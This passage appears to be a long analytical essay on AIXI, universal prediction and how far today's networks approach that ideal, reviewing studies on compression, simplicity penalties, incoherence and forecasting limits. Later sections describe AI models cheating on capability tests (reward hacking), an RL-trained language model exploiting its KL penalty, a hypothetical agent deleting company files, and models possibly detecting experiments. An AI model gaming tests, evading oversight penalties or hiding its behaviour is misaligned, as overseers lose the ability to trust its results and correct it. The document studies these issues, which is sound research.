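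Computation is also a limit. At Landauer's limit, Colossus 2 could erase about 10^37 bits in a year. Even if testing a program took only one erasure, it could test every program only up to a length of about 122 bits. There are about 10^301 programs of 1,000 bits. No machine like this could find general relativity by trying programs in order of length. Human physicists found it another way, so shortcuts exist, but the universal prior doesn't specify how to find them.

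Einstein's discovery of general relativity is the best evidence for Yudkowsky's side. *Einstein's Speed* describes an alternative history in which physicists keep adding corrections to Newton's theory and eventually combine them into general relativity. They then insist that nobody could have guessed it from the unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit alone, without many more experiments. In our world, Einstein had the theory before astronomers confirmed that the sun bends starlight by the amount it predicts. But he worked from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and centuries of astronomy, which provided much more information than three video frames of a falling apple.

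Someone also offered a machine that had discovered physical laws as evidence for the claim about superintelligence. In a LessWrong discussion, *minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a critic pointed out that the machine's designers had told it to look for conserved quantities in a situation chosen because it contained some. The claim's author agreed that the machine did not support the claim, and called the machine "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo".

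Genewein and colleagues raise a similar doubt about language models. They think a modern model trained only on texts written before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, even if it had as much text as today's models. They call this possible inability to form new concepts the abstraction barrier, though they add that large groups of AI systems might become superintelligent anyway. Nobody has run the experiment at that scale. It would be a more useful test for a first superintelligence than the apple, because it uses a system that people could build.

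### Experts and the limits of prediction

Humans provide some evidence about how much a better reasoner can do with the same data. In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016), Kaj Sotala considers the objection that the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much. For example, if small errors in a weather forecast double every two days, instruments a thousand times more precise extend the forecast by only about 20 days.

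Sotala accepts that such limits exist, but doubts that humans are near them. Research on expertise suggests that people become skilled when a field has stable patterns and they get prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters and chess masters have both, but stockbrokers and parole officers mostly don't, and experience does little to improve their predictions. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of ordinary newspaper readers. Superintelligence might not improve such forecasts much either, since the course of the 20th century may have depended on chance events such as which sperm reached a few particular eggs.

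Shorter-term forecasts leave more room for skill. In a tournament that Tetlock helped run, people predicted events such as whether Greece would leave the EU. A Brier score is 0 for perfect foresight, 0.5 for always saying 50%, and 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer. In the first year, the best forecasters scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the best had reached 0.07, roughly the score of someone who is 96% sure of every answer and right 96% of the time. They were also more accurate 300 days ahead than the others were 100 days ahead.

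A ceiling is informative here because the best forecasters were already close to it. A perfect score is 0, so even an omniscient machine could improve on a score of 0.07 by only 0.07. Nobody knows how much room for improvement is left on harder questions or over longer periods.

Sotala expects a machine to improve on people mainly by considering more things at once. Research he cites suggests that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, probably because working memory is limited. A machine's simulations could include thousands. It could also practise predicting human behaviour on the record of conversations online, although in physics it would probably still need new experiments. Better tools can also make a field more predictable, as they did with the weather.

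Sotala concludes that the limits of prediction don't impose much of a practical ceiling on AI, and that a system could still plausibly become a dominant power within days or weeks. The first conclusion is reasonable, since a machine doesn't have to foresee everything to outmanoeuvre people, just as good chess players win without planning the whole game on the first move. The second is much weaker, because he bases it largely on not having found a minimum time for such a rise, and that isn't evidence that it could happen in days.

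### Human progress as a yardstick

Human history may be a better guide than AIXI to what extra intelligence can achieve. The people who made scientific and technological progress had limited time, memory and instruments, as the first superintelligence will.

Some of this evidence suggests that modest improvements can matter a great deal. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Sotala also cites a long-running study of exceptionally talented young people in the United States. About 1% of the general population held a patent, compared with 3.8% of the lowest quarter of the study's top 1%, 7.5% of the highest quarter, and 19% of a separate group selected as the top one in 10,000. Education and ambition may explain part of the difference, but these figures show no sign that extra ability stops being useful within the human range.

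Other evidence suggests that progress takes increasing research effort. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical rate takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that companies could run 18 times as many AI systems as researchers after little more than a year of growth in computing power and efficiency, whereas training people takes much longer. They add that this would speed up only the thinking, since the AI systems would still have to wait for experiments.

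History doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence, though. Hutter cites the economist Robin Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 900 years after the invention of farming and now doubles every 15 years. Human brains can't have changed enough to explain a sixtyfold increase in the growth rate, so most of it must have come from accumulated knowledge, larger populations, machines and trade. A superintelligence would start with everything people have already learned, but it would also depend on factories and power stations that people built at human speed.

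For a system slightly above the human range, I would trust the record of what humans have done more than I would trust AIXI. I wouldn't extend that trust much further, because nobody has ever observed a mind well above the human range.

### Questions a ceiling can answer

Ceilings are most useful when a task depends on information the machine doesn't have or a process it can't speed up. Such limits apply to the first superintelligence as much as to any later one. For example, a one-time pad encrypts a message with a random key as long as the message and never used again. Every message of that length is equally consistent with the encrypted text, so no amount of intelligence can recover the original from that text alone.

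| Question | What the limits establish | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Can it predict fair coin tosses? | It will be right half the time on average | Whether it can measure the coin in flight |
| Can it read a message encrypted with a one-time pad? | Not from the encrypted text alone | Whether it can steal the key |
| Can it play provably perfect chess? | Almost certainly not | Whether any human will ever beat it |
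| Can it work out new physics from old data? | Only if the data favour the new theory, or its prior does | Whether it can find the theory, and which experiment would test it |
| Can it develop a drug in a month? | Not if the necessary trials take longer | Which trials it could shorten or simulate |
| Can it cure ageing? | Almost nothing | Nearly everything |

People most want answers to questions like whether the first superintelligence could repair ageing. Ageing involves ordinary matter, and no known law of physics forbids repairing it. The answer depends on how complicated the biology is, which experiments the superintelligence can run, and what shortcuts it has learned. AIXI's top score doesn't contain any of that information.

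## Whether today's systems are moving towards the ideal

AIXI would be a better guide to the first superintelligence if AI systems were becoming more like it. Genewein and colleagues place universal AI, the ideal that AIXI defines, at the end of a continuum of machine intelligence, and AIXI Labs expects powerful learning agents to converge towards that ideal. Researchers can check part of this on existing systems, and so far they have found better evidence for it in how networks predict than in how they behave.

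### From coin tosses to random programs

Suppose developers train a network on millions of short sequences of coin tosses, each from a coin with a different bias, and then freeze its weights. To predict a new coin well, the network has to estimate the bias from the tosses it has just seen. If every bias was equally common in training, the best estimate of the chance of heads after seven heads in ten tosses is (7 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 67%. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* (2026), a review by researchers at Google DeepMind and the Australian National University, describes an experiment in which trained networks matched the ideal predictions for coins and their internal states corresponded to counts of heads and tails.

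The same reasoning covers any collection of sources. The predictor with the lowest average log-loss is an average of the sources, with each source weighted by its share of the training data. If the sources are random programs, short programs turn up most often, and the weighted average is the universal mixture M. A network could therefore learn to predict as M does without running every program, but only if it were large enough, its training found the best parameters, and the programs had no limit on their length or running time.

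Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) tried a limited version of this in *Learning Universal Predictors*. They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps with 200 memory cells, and trained networks on the first 256 symbols of output. Each network saw about 64 million sequences. Most random programs print nothing of interest, so the researchers made some combinations of instructions more likely, which produced 137 times as many interesting programs. They proved that changing these odds is equivalent to switching to another universal reference machine, so the reference machine can be chosen by choosing the training data.

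M can't be computed, so nobody can measure how far these networks are from it. Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on simpler data, where the next symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it. The largest Transformer almost perfectly matched context tree weighting, which is the best possible predictor for such data and the method used in MC-AIXI-CTW.

But this held only for sequences of the length used in training. On sequences four times longer, the Transformers failed badly, although context tree weighting works just as well at any length. LSTMs, an older type of network that reads one symbol at a time, got worse more gradually. The review suggests that the Transformers probably failed because of how they represent a symbol's position.

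On the outputs of random programs, larger networks predicted better, but the training transferred only slightly to 15 other tasks, such as reversing a string. Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that their networks are universal in the way M is. Their work shows that ordinary training can reproduce an ideal predictor when that predictor is simple enough to compute. It is weak evidence about a superintelligence, because a chess-playing program, for example, would almost never turn up in their random sample and would need far more than 1,000 steps.

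### Practice on noise

In *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation*, Bloem (2025) uses a comparison to explain why random data becomes more useful for training after a computer has processed it. A monkey hitting typewriter keys at random would eventually produce the works of Shakespeare. It would probably produce them sooner at a computer that ran whatever it typed, because a program that prints the works can be shorter than the works themselves.

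Bloem passed random characters through LSTMs with random weights, and often passed the results through further random LSTMs. He trained Transformers on about 20 million of the resulting sequences, then tested them on material they had not been trained on, including Wikipedia, a German book and computer code. Giving all 256 possible characters equal probability gives a loss of 8 bits per character, and the Transformers' loss was much lower. On the real text and code, they also did better than a statistical model that predicted each character from at most the five before it, and larger Transformers did better than smaller ones.

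Sequences produced by a computation tend to share certain patterns. For example, a character that is common near the start will probably be common later. A network that has learned to detect these patterns has an advantage on almost any text, even though it can't learn any English from noise.

The same networks failed at some very simple tasks. One was to predict a sequence in which each block of six random bits is followed by the same six bits in reverse. Half of the bits are predictable, so a perfect predictor's loss averages only 0.5 bits per character. M would soon come close to this because the rule is so short, but Bloem's networks didn't solve the task. He concedes that calling his method universal is a slight overstatement.

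Bloem also found that a network first trained on noise needed about a million fewer examples from Wikipedia or the code of the Linux operating system to roughly match a network that started from scratch. AIXI's great strength is that it learns a lot from little data, so this result brings networks closer to the ideal. The method is inefficient, since it took 20 million artificial examples to save one million real ones, but developers could reuse the same pre-trained network for many tasks.

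### Compressing pictures with a model of text

Any predictor can also compress data, because a symbol it gives probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* reports a test of Chinchilla 70B, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion weights, on small pictures and recorded speech. Although its developers had trained it only on text, it compressed the pictures to 48.0% of their original size, compared with 61.7% for the standard picture format PNG. It compressed the speech to 21.0%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC.

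These figures exclude the size of the model, even though decompressing the files requires the model. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up 140 gigabytes, while each test set was one gigabyte. Networks with up to 20 million weights can beat standard formats even when their own size is included, but only on the kinds of data they trained on. The ability to compress unfamiliar kinds of data seems to appear at an unknown point between 20 million and a few billion weights.

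Researchers can't easily tell how close Chinchilla came to the ideal, because they can measure only its total loss on a text. That loss has three parts: the randomness in the text, the extra loss that even M would incur while it worked out the source, and the gap between M and the network. The first two parts don't depend on the network, so when a new model predicts the same text better than an old one, the new model must be closer to M's performance, unless the old one was already ahead of M. This is the best reason to think that language models are approaching the ideal predictor, but it doesn't show how far they still have to go.

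Other evidence suggests that language models aren't ideal predictors of any kind. Suppose a model has seen some coin tosses and gives the next one a 70% chance of heads. If it then invents further tosses according to its own predictions and treats them as real, its forecast will vary from run to run. But a Bayesian predictor's average forecast across runs has to stay at 70%, because invented tosses contain no new information about the coin. The review cites research that found that leading language models systematically violate this rule.

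Prediction can also replace some planning. DeepMind researchers trained a Transformer on 530 million chess positions, each with an evaluation from the chess engine Stockfish. The model played strong chess and solved difficult puzzles without searching through future moves, much as Self-AIXI is supposed to choose actions without searching through plans. Even with 270 million weights, it remained weaker than Stockfish. It also learned from an engine that already played very well, so the experiment doesn't show that a predictor would learn to play well without one.

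### A short solution that training missed

M favours short programs, so a network that resembles it should favour simple explanations. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to train a network to do this. Ordinary training penalises a network only for bad predictions. They added a penalty for the number of bits needed to describe its weights, so that training would favour simple networks that fit the data. They proved that with some penalties of this kind, Transformers would, in the limit of increasing size, compress any dataset as well as any other method to within a constant, provided training found the best weights.

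One experiment tested such a penalty on the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd or even number of 1s, which needs only a tiny program. It compared networks that started with random weights to one whose weights were worked out by hand. Every network got the training examples right, but their accuracy differed on strings longer than those in training, where guessing scores about 50%.

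| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits to describe the weights | Accuracy on longer strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary | Not measured | 56.4% |
| Random | With the simplicity penalty | 2,800,000 | 60.4% |
| Worked out by hand | With the simplicity penalty | 870 | 100% |

The penalty correctly favoured the handmade network, whose description was about 3,200 times shorter, but training from random weights never came close to finding it. Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network. The good solution there needed weights clustered tightly around several values, but training spread them around just one.

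The experiment covers only one small task, but it shows that a preference for simplicity in the objective can fail to produce a simple network. This matters for the claim that powerful systems converge towards AIXI, because developers get whatever solution their training method can find, even if the ideal solution scores best. A better method might find the short solution to this task, and a superintelligence might invent one, so the experiment doesn't set a limit on future systems.

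### Good averages and rare failures

Even if training worked much better than this and produced a network with almost exactly the same average loss as M, the network could still predict some sequences terribly, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* proves.

For example, a predictor could copy M everywhere except after one opening of about 20 symbols, to which M gives a probability of about one in a million. After that opening, it guesses the next 1,000 symbols at random. Random guessing between two symbols adds at most about 1 bit of loss per symbol, or about 1,000 bits in total. Because the opening occurs in only about one in a million sequences, the extra loss averages at most about a thousandth of a bit per sequence, which no ordinary test would detect. But on a sequence with that opening, the predictor gets about 500 of the 1,000 symbols wrong, even if M would have predicted nearly all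 of them correctly.

If a predictor's loss, averaged over all worlds with the weights used in training, is within η bits of M's, its extra error in a single world of complexity K can still be as large as roughly η · 2^K. Each additional bit of complexity doubles that limit. A model could therefore have excellent benchmark scores and still fail completely in an unusual situation.

These are worst cases, and real networks may do much better. They often do reasonably well on rare inputs because they apply what they learned from common ones. But a first superintelligence would spend much of its time on problems that hardly appeared in its training, such as research nobody has done before. Developers can reduce the risk by training on more examples of important rare tasks, since in the proof the possible damage depends on how much more common a task is in use than in training.

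### A prediction about imitators

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024) derived a prediction from the theory of AIXI and tested part of it on a language model. Critics of AIXI complain that it rarely yields predictions about real AI.

When developers use reinforcement learning on a language model, they often try to prevent strange behaviour by penalising the model for diverging from the original, which imitates human text. The usual penalty, KL divergence, is the average of log₂(p/q), where p is the probability that the agent chooses an action and q is the probability that the original model would choose it. If the agent always takes an action that the original model would take once in 1,024 times, the penalty is 10 bits.

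The penalty compares the agent with the imitator, which may differ from the people it imitates. Suppose a careful office worker would never delete her company's files. Her past behaviour can't prove this, so an imitator trained on it might give deletion a probability of one in 1,000. An agent that deletes the files at that rate incurs no penalty.

The problem is worse in new situations. Suppose the imitator has watched the worker for years, but never during a fire alarm. One hypothesis is that she'll behave normally after an alarm. Another is that she'll then do whatever earns the agent the most reward. Both fit the record equally well. The second takes more bits to describe, but only enough to specify the alarm, the reward, a search for a good plan and one number that the search needs. If these take 100 bits, an ideal imitator has to give the second hypothesis enough weight that an agent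 can follow it for a total penalty of about 100 bits. Over a million actions, that averages 0.0001 bits per action.

Watching the worker for longer hardly helps, because it rules out only strange behaviour that would already have begun, and there is always some simple event that hasn't happened yet. Cohen and colleagues proved that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. The safe size for the total penalty grows just as slowly.

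They then trained Mixtral-8x7B, which was close to the best language model available, using reinforcement learning with the usual penalty. As the theory predicted, the original model tended not to give simple behaviours very low probabilities, and the trained agent exploited this. They describe the result as bad but not catastrophic.

The experiment supports only part of the argument. The theory also assumes that plans for getting nearly the maximum reward are simple, which the experiment doesn't confirm. Cohen and colleagues accept that current systems are too weak to show the full failure. But the theory is proved for a perfect Bayesian imitator, so there is reason to expect the problem to get worse, and systems could become more dangerous, as imitators get closer to that ideal. Cohen and colleagues recommend an imitator that asks a person for help when it isn't sure what that person would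 do. This avoids the problem in theory, but nobody can run the ideal version.

### Counting the cheats

Language models also exploit the tests that people set them. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model can complete half the time. In June 2026 METR reported that the horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, was 11.3, 71 or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating.

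The Legg-Hutter score measures only reward, so it would give full credit for successful cheating. Cheating should therefore count when measuring how close a model is to AIXI, but not when measuring whether it can write working software. A model can improve on one of these measures without improving on the other.

Cheating shows that a model can find a difference between the test and the task, and that its training didn't stop it from using that difference. But as Turner argued, it doesn't show that reward is the model's goal. The model may have a habit of taking shortcuts, whereas AIXI cheats only when cheating would increase its expected reward.

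Højmark and colleagues' method of giving models contrasting beliefs could help to distinguish a model with a habit of cheating from a reward-seeker. Suppose researchers convince a model that a shortcut will pass the visible tests but that the final graders will give it zero. A model with a habit of cheating might take the shortcut anyway, while a reward-seeker would do the work. An honest model would also do the work, so researchers would also need a case where the graders reward something that the user has clearly asked the model not to do.

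Tests like these become less reliable as models become more capable. A much stronger model might detect the experiment or discount what the researchers told it about the graders. If cheating seems to disappear in later models, developers may have fixed their training, as the reward-as-signal argument predicts, or the models may be cheating in ways nobody notices.

### Whether errors become more coherent

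Every action AIXI takes serves the same goal, even when its beliefs are wrong. If AI systems are becoming more like AIXI, their behaviour should become more consistent as they improve. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues reported evidence for this in 2025. When they asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, larger models had more consistent preferences.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied mistakes instead of preferences and found a more complicated picture. They gave models the same task at least 30 times and divided the error into bias, which is the same every time, and variance, which changes between attempts. They define incoherence as variance's share of the total error.

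For example, suppose one rifle's shots land 3 centimetres to the left of the target on average, with a variance of 1. Its average squared error is 3² + 1 = 10, so its incoherence is 10%. A second rifle's shots land 1 centimetre to the left on average, with a variance of 4. Its average squared error is 1² + 4 = 5, but its incoherence is 80%. The second rifle is more accurate, but a larger share of its error is random.

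Hägele and colleagues tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, along with a family of open models called Qwen3, on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. They also trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. The results point in different directions:

| What changed | Where they tested it | What happened to incoherence |
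|---|---|---|
| The model happened to reason or act for longer | Science questions and programming | Rose |
| Researchers gave the model a larger reasoning budget | Science questions | Fell slightly for most models |
| The model was larger | Easy general-knowledge questions | Fell |
| The model was larger | The hardest general-knowledge questions | Stayed the same or rose, though the trend was noisy |
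| The network was larger | Imitating the step-by-step algorithm | Rose |
| Researchers averaged several answers | Science questions | Fell |

Hard questions usually take longer, but difficulty doesn't fully explain why longer reasoning is more incoherent. Among attempts at the same question, the long ones were more incoherent than the short ones but about equally accurate. In the step-by-step task, larger networks learned the right goal faster than they learned to pursue it consistently.

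These results don't necessarily conflict with Mazeika's. A model can consistently prefer one outcome to another and still make random mistakes when pursuing the one it prefers, as people often do. Variable behaviour can also serve a single goal, as when a burglar tries a different window every night. Hägele and colleagues measure errors against the answer that people wanted, so their method could classify some purposeful behaviour as incoherent.

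"The Hot Mess of AI" concludes that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue the wrong goal consistently, partly because systems that optimise a fixed goal are extremely rare among all possible systems of the same general kind. This argument has the same weakness as predicting that AI will seek power because most randomly chosen goals would lead it to. Developers don't choose systems at random, and they work hard to make them pursue goals.

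The experiments are also limited evidence about a superintelligence. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the largest Qwen3 model had 32 billion weights. More importantly, how hard a question is depends on who answers it. Larger models became more coherent on easy questions, and nearly everything people find hard would be easy for a superintelligence. It might therefore be very coherent on any task people could set it, and incoherent only on problems far beyond human ability.

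It could also correct its own random errors by averaging independent answers. Averaging E answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged. If the second rifle's shots were averaged in groups of 32, its variance would fall from 4 to 0.125 and its incoherence from 80% to about 11%. Hägele and colleagues point out that this rarely works for actions in the real world, because nobody can undo them and try again. But a system that can simulate its plans could average many of them before it acts.

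Hägele and colleagues believe that, on the tasks they used, the training goal didn't differ meaningfully from what the developers intended. They expect different results when developers reward the wrong thing. They worry that as a model becomes more capable, its random errors and its failures to learn the training goal may both shrink, leaving the mistake in the goal as the main source of error. Their experiments couldn't show whether this happens.
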